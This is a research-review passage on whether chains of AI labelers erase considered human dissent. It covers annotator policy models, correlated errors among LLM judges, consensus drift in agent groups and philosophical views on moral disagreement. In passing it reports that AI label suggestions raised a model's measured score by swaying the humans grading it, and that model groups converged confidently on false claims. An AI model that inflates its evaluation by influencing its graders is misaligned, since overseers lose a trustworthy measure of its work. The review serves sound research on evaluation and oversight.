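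Their first model took a post and a description of a rater and predicted how offensive that rater would find the post, from 0 to 4. A second model predicted which group the post targeted. Together, the models predicted the ratings of people in that group. The average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating fell by less than a quarter, from 0.76 for a model that had no information about the raters to 0.59. The second model identified exactly the right groups for only 58 of 100 posts.

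The descriptions combined demographic details with answers to a survey about online content. Adding the survey answers lowered the error for individual raters as much as adding demographics did, from 0.88 with the text alone to 0.79, and adding both lowered it to 0.69. The most useful single trait was whether a rater thought toxic posts were a problem, followed by race, but neither alone lowered the error by more than 0.01.

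The combined description may also have identified individual raters rather than groups, because fewer than 9 percent of the distinct profiles belonged to more than one rater. The model could then have learned some raters' habits from their other ratings. Fleisig and colleagues also found variation within the targeted groups, and they warn against treating any group as having a single opinion.

### Inferring a rater's rules

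Oesterling and colleagues developed Annotator Policy Models, which use each rater's labels, rather than their demographics, to find a short set of rules that would reproduce those labels.

The researchers first used GPT-4o to list safety-relevant words and phrases from the BeaverTails safety dataset. After merging near-duplicates, they had a vocabulary of 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". A program then marked which concepts appeared in each text, about ten on average. It recorded only that a text mentioned a weapon, for example, and the next step addressed whether the mention was harmful.

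Finally, the researchers fitted two versions of a small model to each rater's labels. One gives every concept a weight of zero or more and adds up the weights of the concepts present in the text. The other learns rules such as "unsafe if the text contains both A and B, or if it contains C". Both treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it. To compare two raters, the researchers look for rules that one has and the other lacks.

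They tested the method on five language models acting as raters. The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 80 percent, but the 20 results for these models range from 71 to 83 percent, and only 5 exceed 80. Accuracy can also overstate how well the method works when a rater calls most texts safe. The version with explicit rules caught between 47 and 78 percent of the texts each model had labeled unsafe, so for one model it missed about half.

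The researchers ran two other tests of whether the inferred rules were the right ones. In the first, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The inferred rules relied on drug-related concepts in the first run and weapon-related concepts in the second, as they should. The method can therefore recover a blunt difference in policy when the vocabulary covers it.

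In the second test, GPT-4o edited texts that a rater had labeled unsafe, changing as little as possible while removing the concepts that, according to the inferred rules, had led to the label. If the rules were correct, the rater should then change its label. The rater's new labels matched the rules' predictions for most of the edited texts, although some edits only added a disclaimer and left the dangerous content in place. This is like checking a person's reason by changing the detail it depends on, except that the rater doesn't have to give a reason. The raters in both tests were language models, which can relabel an edited text on request.

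Oesterling and colleagues then wrote a new vocabulary that also described behavior, such as "model: asks a follow-up question", and compared each DICES rater's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels. Besides the raters who judged the user's words and those who objected to changes of subject, they found some who objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had accepted such answers, but a friendly question can encourage the user to continue, and the policy didn't make clear whether that was acceptable.

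They also fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. For example, when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, college-educated raters tended to call the answer unsafe, perhaps because it could pass for medical advice, while raters with a high school education or less tended to call it safe. For most groups, some rules picked out conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The rules explained fewer of these objections for Gen Z, women, white raters and college graduates. These were also the largest groups in their categories, so the overall majority was already more like them.

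These findings are useful more as leads to follow up than as measurements. Oesterling and colleagues say they used ratings from all 123 people, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues excluded for low-quality work. With hundreds of possible concepts and only 350 conversations, some rules will fit a rater by luck. When the researchers refitted the weighted version 1,000 times on random portions of the data, most weights barely changed, but some weights for racial groups changed more because those groups were smaller.

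The method also can't find a pattern that depends on a concept missing from its vocabulary. If the concepts for the tablets answer are "medication", "dementia" and "asks for advice", a rater who objects to deception will appear careless, objecting to some questions about dementia and not others. And because every concept can only make a text count as less safe, the models can't represent a reason in favor of an answer, such as the harm a patient would suffer without his medicine. Oesterling and colleagues concede that the rules show what raters disagree about but not why.

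### Shared mistakes and solitary dissent

A pattern in raters' labels does not prove that the raters are right, or even that their labels mean what they seem to mean. The DICES raters who mistakenly judged the user's words did so consistently enough for Oesterling and colleagues to detect the pattern.

Shared biases leave patterns too. Fleisig and colleagues recount a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that raters were less likely to call a text offensive if they knew that it was in African American English or that its author was probably Black. Without that information, the raters' labels would have followed the text's dialect, which is a poor reason to call something offensive. One extra fact could weaken this pattern, which suggests that the raters were misreading the texts more than expressing a settled value. A model trained on such labels can learn the connection with dialect as easily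 as a sound rule, so relabeling would be more likely to spread this error than to remove it.

A team can learn more from a pattern by identifying what the labels vary with and comparing that with the instructions. If the labels vary with something raters were told to ignore, as in DICES, the cause is probably a misunderstanding. If they vary with something the instructions don't cover, such as follow-up questions, the policy is ambiguous. A pattern is more likely to reflect a difference in values when the labels vary with a relevant detail that raters have noticed and that the instructions leave to their judgment. Even then, the developer would have to ask some of the raters whether that detail was their reason.

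The opposite inference, that scattered dissent comes from mistakes, is weaker still, because a rater may have a considered objection that doesn't follow group lines. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added demographic information to models that predicted how individual raters would label toxic content, and the predictions did not improve significantly. The fallacy in the title is assuming that a group's average explains what any one member does.

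A person's ratings can be predictable even when their group's are not. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 saw one person's ratings of 100 prompts and predicted that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by an average of about 20 points out of 100, compared with about 25 when it saw the panel's average ratings instead. Part of this gain may come from people who give high or low scores to everything, but it shows that a rater's own ratings contain information that is lost in the average. Demographic comparisons would miss a rater who objects to hidden medicine every time but is the only one who does.

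The developer needs enough similar cases to find that rater's pattern. If a dataset has only two answers about hidden medicine, a rater who mislabels one answer in ten has a 1 percent chance of labeling both "harmful". With as many raters as DICES had, about one would do so by accident, and the developer could not tell that person from a lone rater who really objects.

A group's pattern of dissent can be found only if enough of its members are among the raters. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) notes that older adults can hold different views on aging from crowd workers, most of whom are younger. If one rater in 50 is over 70, most panels of ten will have nobody of that age, and the rest will usually have one. An older rater who objects to deceiving the father would then appear in the data as one dissenter on one item.

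## How could a chain of AI labelers be tested for both effects at once?

A developer can test for both effects by putting known errors and considered dissent into the first dataset, running the chain for several generations, and counting how much of each remains. The developer has to know the origin of these labels in advance because a finished dataset doesn't show whether a lone "harmful" label was a mistake or a considered judgment.

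### Planting errors and dissent

Suppose a team has 10,000 chatbot answers, each rated by ten people. The raters agree unanimously on 9,800 answers and split seven to three on the other 200. On 100 of the split answers, the three minority labels are errors the team planted. On the other 100, the minority labels reflect considered disagreement, which the team confirmed with a blind retest and the raters' stated reasons.

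The team runs this dataset through two pipelines, A and B, for five generations each, then asks each final model to label every item many times. A minority label counts as surviving if the model gives it at least half as often as the raters did, which here means at least 15 percent of the time. The results below are invented for illustration, and the last column assumes that each minority label either keeps its full 30 percent share or disappears.

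| | Planted errors removed | Considered dissents kept | Labels that match the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 99.4% |
| After chain A | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 99.7% |
| After chain B | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 99.9% |

Judged by the agreement rate, both chains cleaned the data about equally well, with B perhaps slightly ahead. But B removed 90 percent of the errors and 90 percent of the dissents, so it treated them alike, while chain A did roughly what the denoising explanation predicts. A chain could also do worse than B by removing the dissents and keeping the errors, for example if the model shares the misunderstanding that caused the errors.

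With 100 items of each kind, chance could move any of these counts by six to eight points, which is too little to explain a gap of 80 against 10. Detecting a gap of 60 against 50 would take about 400 dissents per chain. The team should also run each pipeline several times, because all the items in one run depend on the same models and may survive or disappear together.

The errors and the dissents have to be equally common, or the rarer kind may disappear first just because it is rarer. They should also cover the same topics. The errors should resemble real human mistakes, since retraining helped much more with artificial noise than with human ones. Some could be misread drug names, and others could come from rating the user's request instead of the chatbot's reply. The team should count the two kinds of error separately, because relabeling may correct only the scattered misreadings.

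The dissents need some repetition too, because a model can hardly tell a single objection from a mistake. Twenty dissents on each of five grounds would give a chain a fair chance to learn the reasons for the objections. The team could also hold back some hidden-medicine cases and test the final model on them, since relabeling often involves new items.

The team has to check each item separately, because the total number of "harmful" labels can be right even when some of the original ones have been lost. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses a similar threshold for generated data. It forecasts the chance that a rare part of the data falls below a set fraction of its original share within a fixed number of generations, and it allows for chains in which that share recovers between rounds.

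The human work is manageable at this scale. If the team had to check 300 split items to find 100 solid dissents, the checking would take about 100 hours of rater time at the pace of Weber-Genzel and colleagues' procedure.

### The nearest experiment

No published study appears to have followed validated minority labels through several generations of models. Guo, Wu and Yiu's *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* has the closest design, but it measured language structure, not values.

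The researchers used two language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy then wrote the passages for the next generation. Because every generation started from the same original model, only the data could carry changes forward. They ran the chains for ten generations and repeated each condition with five random seeds.

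One measure was how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. For LLaMA-2, it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The early rise could have come from removing inconsistencies in the human text, or from the model's bias toward regular patterns. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran the chain again from 50,000 passages generated by an artificial grammar with no irregular forms, so there were no inconsistencies to remove. This time the measure started at 0.52, reached 0.54 in the third generation and then fell to 0.33.

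Guo and colleagues conclude that the clean start rules out noise removal as the explanation for the rise, which seems too strong. The rise from the clean start was only 0.02, a third as large as the rise from natural text and smaller than the spread among the five unfiltered runs at generation ten (0.29 to 0.33). Noise removal could still account for much of the early rise in natural text, but it is a poor explanation for the later fall, which happened from both starting points.

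The control is still worth copying. A team could run one chain on a dataset that contains the 100 dissents but no planted errors. If the dissents disappear there too, their loss can't be a side effect of correcting the errors.

Guo and colleagues also varied which passages reached the next generation. They kept everything, a random 70 percent, or the 70 percent that a larger model scored highest. The larger model judged whether a passage could answer questions about its content, was consistent, and could be summarized faithfully. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2 after ten generations.

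| | At the start | No filter | Random filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of form and meaning | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Share of regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The random filter made no detectable difference, so the quality filter's effect must have come from which passages it selected, not from shrinking the dataset. A scoring model from a different family gave almost the same result.

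Irregular verbs are the closest thing in this experiment to considered dissent, because forms like "wrung" are rare but correct. By the third generation, the models were replacing such forms with ones like "wringed". Common irregular verbs lasted much longer, and at generation ten the models still used "went" in 94 percent of the contexts that called for it. Without a filter, irregular forms declined by 42.7 percent. The process replaced correct exceptions with a rule that didn't apply to them, so this decline wasn't noise removal. Rare sentence constructions also fared worse than common ones, with the rarest quarter keeping 32 percent of its original diversity and the most common quarter keeping 88 percent.

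Even the quality filter only slowed the loss to 15.3 percent of irregular forms. A similar filter would also be hard to build for moral labels. Most people can agree that a passage is incoherent, but a filter for good objections needs a way to judge which objections are good, and human colleagues often rejected reasons that the writers still defended.

Guo and colleagues ran each condition just five times, and they estimate that their 95 percent confidence intervals contain the true value only 81 to 83 percent of the time. The difference between the quality filter and the other two conditions is large enough that this probably doesn't change the ranking.

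### Chains that pass on labels

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, built a setup closer to a relabeling chain. Each classifier learned from labels its predecessor gave to newly generated images. Minority groups fared worse even when only the labels changed between generations. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where each generation trained on both generated images and predicted labels from the last, accuracy fell by 15 percent and the minority group disappeared from the data.

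The minority groups were people in the images, though, not raters who disagreed about the images. The starting labels also came from a classifier that Wyllie and colleagues had trained on the original dataset as a stand-in for the truth. That may be good enough for visible features of a face. For the tablets, such a classifier would probably have learned to answer "acceptable", and the three objections would be lost before the first generation.

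Muhumuza and colleagues counted how often models agreed with minority raters on the HateXplain posts, but they covered only one generation and had no retest to show which of those raters meant their labels.

The first round may show whether a full run is necessary. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, found that bias amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. A team could therefore train one model on the seven-to-three items and check whether it answers seven to three. If it answers 97 to 3, as one model did in the opinion-mixture experiments, the team already has reason to expect the chain to amplify the majority answer. A result near seven to three would be less conclusive, since small losses add up over later rounds.

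### Keeping the test from causing the effect

Some convergence comes from the software. Language models choose words with random draws, which a number called a seed makes repeatable. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that variety in the text collapsed quickly when every request in every generation used the same seed. When they changed the seed each generation, or gave each request its own, variety stayed near its starting level through the third generation. The loss of variety could also persist after the shared seed was removed. After three generations with the shared seed, one favored phrase still opened 46 percent of a model's samples when the researchers switched to separate seeds.

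Similar reuse in a labeling chain could push a model to one side of a split, and the team would mistake this artifact for lost dissent. Prompts need the same care because small choices such as wording and model can shift labeling results by 12 to 85 percentage points, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports. If the instructions change between generations, the team can't tell whether the chain or the new wording removed an objection. Camuffo and colleagues would avoid using language models as labelers where disagreement among human experts is meaningful.

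The team also has to decide whether each generation replaces the old labels or adds to them. Earlier work summarized in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) found that accumulating data avoids collapse, while training each generation on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data leads to slow degradation. Both versions are worth running. In the accumulating version, the 100 dissents stay in the dataset, so counting them there would always give a perfect score. The team has to count them in the last model's labels instead.

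### Why the human reference has to be independent

To count survivors, the team needs human judgments that the chain hasn't influenced. Asking people to review the model's labels doesn't provide such judgments. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) showed this in an experiment with 410 annotators.

The annotators tagged excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. Five people read each of 200 excerpts. One group worked without AI suggestions, and the others saw tags suggested by GPT-4, shown as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with a Llama model and with conversations from Boston.

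The tags chosen by a majority of annotators overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 percent without suggestions and by 81 to 87 percent with them. When the tags were already highlighted, unanimous overlap rose from 8 to 38 percent. The annotators who saw suggestions weren't simply rushing, since they took no less time than the unassisted group and failed the attention checks about as often. They also felt more confident.

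The suggestions changed what the data appeared to show. Unassisted annotators found 4 excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's tags found 19. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look like a much better labeler. Its F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted majority and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

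These were crowd workers tagging themes, and experts making moral judgments might resist the suggestions more. Some of the suggestions may also have been right, so the study doesn't prove that the assisted tags were worse. It does show that a model can raise its score by influencing the people who grade it.

Reviewers who wrongly accept a chain's changes would hide the loss that the team is looking for. Suppose chain B has changed 90 of the 100 dissents to "acceptable", and the team asks reviewers to check its labels. If they accept 72 of those changes, the reviewed reference contains only 28 dissents. Chain B kept 10 of them, so its survival rate appears to be 36 percent when it is really 10 percent.

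Data from the chain itself is no better for testing it. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small Qwen model on biographies that it had partly written. Over five rounds, its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55 on each round's own training data. But on biographies written by people, the gap between men and women in how well the model identified their professions grew from 13.18 to 19.38, and the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 42 to 32 percent. When the researchers prompted the model with complete examples instead of the openings of real biographies, the gap rose to 18.82 and then returned to 13.45. In both setups, perplexity on the chain's own data kept improving.

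A panel of other models can also be a poor reference for checking whether rare judgments survive. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), four language models labeled Bengali social media posts, and all of them relied heavily on default answers such as "neutral" and avoided the rarer labels.

### Frozen reference sets

A frozen reference set is a collection of items and human judgments that a team fixes before the first generation, keeps out of all training data, and never lets a model revise. For this test, it should contain every rater's label and reason, not just the majority label.

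Keeping sets of labels separate is ordinary practice. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a study of labeling tutoring sessions, experts produced 825 labels while writing the instructions, and the researchers kept these apart from both the data used to revise the instructions and the test set. A frozen set for a relabeling chain needs the same separation, but it must stay separate through every generation.

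A common way of cleaning data would bias this test in the model's favor. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends inspecting the items where a model disagrees with the human labels and correcting clear mistakes. This is sensible for improving a dataset, but it misses the errors that the model shares. If the human labels contain 100 errors and the model shares 40 of them, the inspection can find at most 60. Every correction also moves the human labels closer to the model's and raises its score.

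People will still find mistakes in a frozen set. They can correct these without seeing any model's label, save the result as a new version, and rescore every generation on it. The team should also keep a second set sealed until the end, because if ten pipelines are compared on the first set, the winner may have done well partly by luck.

Freezing creates a problem because people change their minds while the chain runs. After the last generation, the team can ask the original dissenters to label their items again without showing them the models' labels. If 10 of the 100 have changed their minds for good reasons, the fair count for each chain is the number of the remaining 90 dissents it kept.

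## Does agreement among AI labelers show that a moral judgment is right?

A test with planted dissents can show that a chain removed them, but not whether it should have kept them. A developer might reply that if nine capable models from different companies all label the tablets answer "acceptable", then it probably is acceptable, and the three people who objected were probably wrong.

This argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem generalizes the calculation in which eleven raters were more accurate than one. Under certain conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces developers' trust in panels of AI judges to this theorem.

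Like voting on labels, the theorem assumes a right answer, judges who are better than chance at finding it, and independent mistakes. For the tablets, philosophers dispute whether there is a right answer, and nobody can check whether the judges are better than chance without already knowing that answer. Researchers can test whether the judges' mistakes are independent on questions whose answers they do know.

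### How independent are language models?

Kohli had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had judged every item. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of the 100 people, then measured how closely each pair of models' errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the two models get exactly the same items wrong. All pairs averaged 0.391 on the main dataset.

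A formula from survey statistics converts this average into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. Kohli also simulated independent judges with the same error rates as the real ones on easy, medium and hard items. The table compares them with the real panel, and its last row comes from a separate test on a standard benchmark for reward models. Accuracy is in percent.

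| Task | Independent votes the panel was worth | Panel's majority | Best single model | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one statement make another true? | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| The same task with other texts | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| Which of two explanations fits better? | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better? | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

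On the main dataset, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1 percent. Independent judges would have been wrong on 0.02 percent.

The obvious remedies did little. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies, so using models from several companies doesn't guarantee independence. Giving more accurate models more weight closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real and simulated panels.

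This affects how much confidence a developer can place in a unanimous verdict. Suppose two labels start out equally likely and each judge is right 70 percent of the time. If nine independent judges agree, the odds that they are right are about 2,000 to 1. If the panel is equivalent to only two independent judges, the odds are about 5 to 1.

Some of the models' shared errors may not be real mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If 100 people split 52 to 48 on an item and all nine models side with the 48, all nine count as wrong. But this can't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

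Studies of other tasks also find that models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent, and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from a separate study and events that surprise everyone account for part of the models' correlation.

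Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. That could be because developers increasingly train models on similar data in similar ways. The correlation could also be partly an artifact, because when two very good models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key is sometimes wrong.

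None of these studies measured moral labels, and their method can't simply be applied to them. Calculating how often models err together requires knowing the correct answers, and in a contested moral case the correct answer is what people disagree about. A developer can measure how often the models agree about hidden medicine, but that rate would be the same whether they had all found the right answer or all inherited the same mistake.

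### Agreement when there is nothing to find

Language models also reach agreement on questions that have no right answer. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had agents, each a running copy of a model, play a game with three meaningless five-letter strings. At each step, one randomly chosen agent picked a string, and another added it to its memory of the last 20 strings it had heard. In a typical group of 24, eight agents ran on a large model, eight on a medium one and eight on a small one from the same family. At the start, each agent's memory was filled with a single string, which was different for each model size.

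In all seven model families, the groups most often settled on the string that the strongest model started with. Groups of two settled on the larger model's string in 67 to 83 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. When three models of similar size from different families were grouped together, their strings prevailed in 39, 36 and 25 percent of trials, so none clearly dominated. Minegishi and colleagues think that a larger model repeats the most common string in its memory more consistently, which makes it less likely to switch and gives it more influence over the others.

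The agents in this game made no mistake, because their prompt described players choosing a label for the same thing over repeated interactions, and settling on one string is a sensible way to do that. But the game shows that a group can become unanimous, and that the strongest model's choice can prevail, when no answer is better than another. Unanimity alone therefore doesn't show that a group has discovered anything.

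El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, found a similar drift on questions that do have answers. They gave groups of 32 agents math problems with two options and let them exchange messages for eight rounds. Each option was correct half the time, but among agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, the share choosing one of the options fell from 39 to 16 percent. (The text describes this as a share of agents, while the graph's caption describes groups.) A group that answers this way could be right at most 66 percent of the time. El and colleagues report the drift for only one of their four models.

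Their main result on mathematics supports the argument from consensus. With all four models, groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse, and agents with the correct answer had more influence on their neighbors. So discussion can lead models toward the truth, at least when a good argument for the right answer is easy to recognize.

The groups also shifted on political statements, such as whether billionaires should exist in a just society. The share of groups leaning to the right rose from 75 to 96 percent for one model, from 52 to 67 percent for another and from 30 to 37 percent for a third, while the fourth barely changed. These statements have no answer key, so we can't check whether the groups were learning or drifting. A developer who saw only the growing agreement could not tell the political discussions from the mathematical ones.

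The opinions a group starts with can also decide what it agrees on. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 50 agents, repeatedly telling one agent at a time what the others thought and asking which of two opinions it supported. On a question about gender and biological sex, agents running on Gemma 3 27B settled on self-identification when the group began evenly divided. When 90 percent began with the opposing view, nearly every group kept that view. With the same model, groups could get stuck on either side in this way for more than 60 percent of about 100 opinion pairs. On a few others, such as renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the group returned to the same answer wherever it began.

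De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the view opposite to the model's own leaning. This seems to give the leaning too much credit, since it could be wrong. But their results show that for many questions, the same agents would have agreed just as firmly on the opposite view if they had started with a different majority.

Groups of models can also agree on false claims. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that groups of very small models reliably became confident in claims known to be false, while groups running on four of the other models rejected them. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), model groups agreed more than the human groups they were imitating, and on one version of a logic puzzle they agreed almost completely, mostly on wrong answers.

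An agent may also say it agrees before the model has fully changed internally. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposite positions on subjective choices and let them talk for ten rounds. The copies moved toward agreement, and on average they stated it before the internal activity that the researchers associated with agreement had fully shifted. This internal measure fluctuated too much within single conversations to show whether any particular agent had been persuaded.

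Convergence isn't inevitable. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that a rule that pushes opinions toward the extremes best described the behavior of one of six models. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) found that mixing different agents made groups less likely to get stuck on a biased answer. Minegishi and colleagues' results suggest that the mix should not include one model much stronger than the rest.

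### Talking agents and successive labelers

These experiments apply only partly to relabeling. Agents in a discussion influence each other directly and can return to their old opinions in the next round. In a relabeling chain, each labeler affects the next only through its labels, and once an objection is lost, a later generation can recover it only if its prior leads it to raise the objection again.

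The starting majority may also matter more in groups than in chains. In the theory of iterated learning, a long chain settles on the models' prior wherever it began, whereas De Marzo and colleagues' groups could stay with the starting majority. Real training lies between the two, since the models Liu and colleagues trained on mixed survey answers moved toward whichever group supplied most of the data.

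Kohli's panel is closer to a single relabeling round, because its judges labeled items separately and a vote combined the results. A pipeline that shows models each other's labels before they decide would have both the shared errors Kohli measured and the conformity seen in the discussions.

### What "noise" means in a moral judgment

Relabeling can remove noise only if there is something for the noise to obscure. Philosophers have not settled what moral judgments are, and the answer determines what the noise would be obscuring.

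Moral realists think there are moral facts, so deceiving the father is either wrong or not, whatever anyone thinks. On this view, noise is any departure from those facts, and even a considered judgment can be noise, whether it comes from a dissenter or the majority. Asking a labeler to judge the same case again helps to find slips, but it can't show whether a consistent judgment is true. Agreement can still be evidence, provided the labelers have some way of detecting moral facts and haven't simply learned the same answer from the same texts.

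A. J. Ayer, by contrast, held in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing a feeling about it, and that this expression is neither true nor false. If so, the jury theorem doesn't apply, because there is no correct answer for raters to find, and their vote resembles an opinion poll. Labels can still contain noise, since a rater can hit the wrong button, or object to the answer only because they mistook the tablets for sedatives. Ayer thought that most moral arguments were really about factual questions, such as what the tablets were.

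Later philosophers in this tradition allowed for more kinds of mistake. Simon Blackburn argued in *Spreading the Word* (1984) that people who see moral judgments as expressions of attitude can still call an attitude mistaken, roughly if the person would give it up on becoming better informed, more consistent or more sympathetic. On this view, a rater who has never thought about how the father feels could be mistaken without having misread anything.

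On a third family of views, a moral judgment is right if people would still hold it after full reflection, and noise is whatever reflection would remove. This leaves open whether everyone would reach the same judgment. Sharon Street argues in "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008) that what a person has reason to do depends on the values they start with. If she is right, two careful people could reach opposite verdicts on the tablets without either making an error, and a unanimous label would misstate one of their verdicts.

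The table applies these views to four labels on the tablets answer. The last is a majority label, included because labelers in the majority can be careless too.

| Label and its origin | If there are moral facts | If judgments express attitudes | If rightness is what survives reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful", wrong button | A slip that could be right by luck | Expresses no attitude of the rater's | A slip, with no judgment behind it |
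| "Harmful", took the tablets for sedatives | Rests on a false belief, but could be right by luck | An attitude toward a different case | Unlikely to survive the correction |
| "Harmful", objects to the deception after long thought | Noise only if the deception is permissible | Not noise | Not noise, unless reflection would lead everyone to one answer |
| "Acceptable", never noticed the deception | Could be right by luck | Sincere but uninformed | May not survive noticing it |

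All three views count the first two labels as defective, so a developer can correct such labels without choosing among the views. The views disagree about the third label, the considered dissent. If a developer says that relabeling removed noise from cases like this one, that implies either that the dissenter got a moral fact wrong or that the dissenter would have changed their mind on further reflection.

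### Rawls on considered judgments and reasonable disagreement

John Rawls gave the best-known account of moral reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It starts from considered judgments, which people make when their moral abilities are least likely to be distorted. Rawls set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Considered dissent, as the term is used for labels, meets a weaker standard, because a rater could repeat and defend a judgment that serves their own interests.

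Rawls then compares these judgments with general principles that might explain them, and revises the judgments or the principles until they fit. He calls the result reflective equilibrium. Suppose the rater who objects to the tablets answer adopts the principle that nobody should ever deceive a patient. She then considers a nurse who tells a man with dementia that his late wife is out shopping, to spare him from hearing of her death again, and she thinks the nurse did right. She has to give up that judgment, narrow the principle, or perhaps change her mind about the tablets. If she changes her mind about the tablets, she has learned something, and her first label was not a slip. Voting on labels involves no such comparison or revision.

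Rawls's early paper "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951) did require that competent judges at other times and places had reached the same judgment in similar cases. But it also required that they had not reached it by consciously applying an ethical principle, because Rawls wanted to use the judgments to test principles. A company that trains its models on a written statement of values, as Anthropic does, therefore can't use the models' agreement as independent support for those values. In the hidden medicine case, the answers of nine models that had learned the same rule would show the developer what the rule implies, which can be useful, but not whether the rule is right.

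In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked why people who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree. He listed several causes, which he called the burdens of judgment, and most of them apply to the case of the tablets. The evidence is complicated, since a son can't easily tell how much his father understands. People who agree that health and honesty both matter can weigh them differently. "Harmful" is vague in cases like this. And someone who has nursed a parent through dementia has experience that others lack.

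Rawls distinguished these causes of disagreement from prejudice, self-interest and errors of reasoning. He thought free discussion would not bring reasonable people to a single view on such matters, though he did not conclude that no moral view is true. If he is right, and the models suddenly agree on a case with all these features, their shared training is a more likely explanation than nine separate discoveries of the right answer.

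### Should the dissenters give way?

Some philosophers would ask dissenters to doubt themselves more. In "Epistemology of Disagreement" (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets 43 dollars each and the other gets 45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, because neither has a reason, apart from the disagreement itself, to think the other made the mistake. Adam Elga defended a similar position, the equal weight view, in "Reflection and Disagreement" (2007). On this view, someone whose peer disagrees with them should think the peer as likely to be right as they would have thought before learning who gave which answer.

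The three raters who objected to the tablets answer know that seven other people, and perhaps nine models, disagree with them. If they regard these as peers, the equal weight view seems to imply that they should doubt themselves. How much they should doubt themselves depends on how reliable people are about such questions and how independently they judge. If all ten raters judge independently, "acceptable" and "harmful" start out equally likely, and each rater is right 70 percent of the time, the majority in a seven-to-three split has a 97 percent chance of being right. If each rater is right 55 percent of the time, the chance is 69 percent. The nine models would count as roughly two more independent votes if their errors were as closely related as in Kohli's tests.

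Under the equal weight view, the seven should also be less sure than if everyone had agreed, because three peers disagree with them. The view therefore supports a label with a degree of confidence attached, but not a dataset that shows all ten raters agreeing.

It is also unclear who counts as a peer. The friends at the restaurant can compare how often each has got sums right, but there is no agreed record for moral questions. Elga discusses two people who disagree about abortion. They usually disagree about many related questions too, so each has grounds for thinking the other less reliable on the subject, and the equal weight view doesn't require either to give way. A rater who thinks the models are too tolerant of deception in general could likewise consider them less reliable, but this reasoning makes it easy to dismiss anyone who often disagrees with you.

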